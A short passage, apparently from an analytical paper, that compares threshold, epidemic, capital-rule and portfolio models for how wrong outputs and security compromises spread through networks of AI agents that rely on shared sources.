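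For wrong outputs, the threshold models of Watts and of Gai and Kapadia apply to agents that follow a majority of their sources. An epidemic model suits agents that check each message separately. Detering and colleagues' capital rule could be adapted to set how many false sources an agent must withstand, with a higher number for agents that use more sources. This would protect agents only if their sources did not share a model or copy one another. Eisenberg and Noe's payment rules do not apply, because copying an error creates new harm instead of dividing an existing loss.

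Models of epidemics on uneven networks fit security compromises best, particularly when the infection starts at a hub. The finding that hubs can protect a network against random failures does not carry over to deliberate attacks. Portfolio models can still estimate the damage from a compromised provider, but the probability of a compromise is hard to estimate from past frequencies, because attackers adapt to defences and prefer targets with many users.
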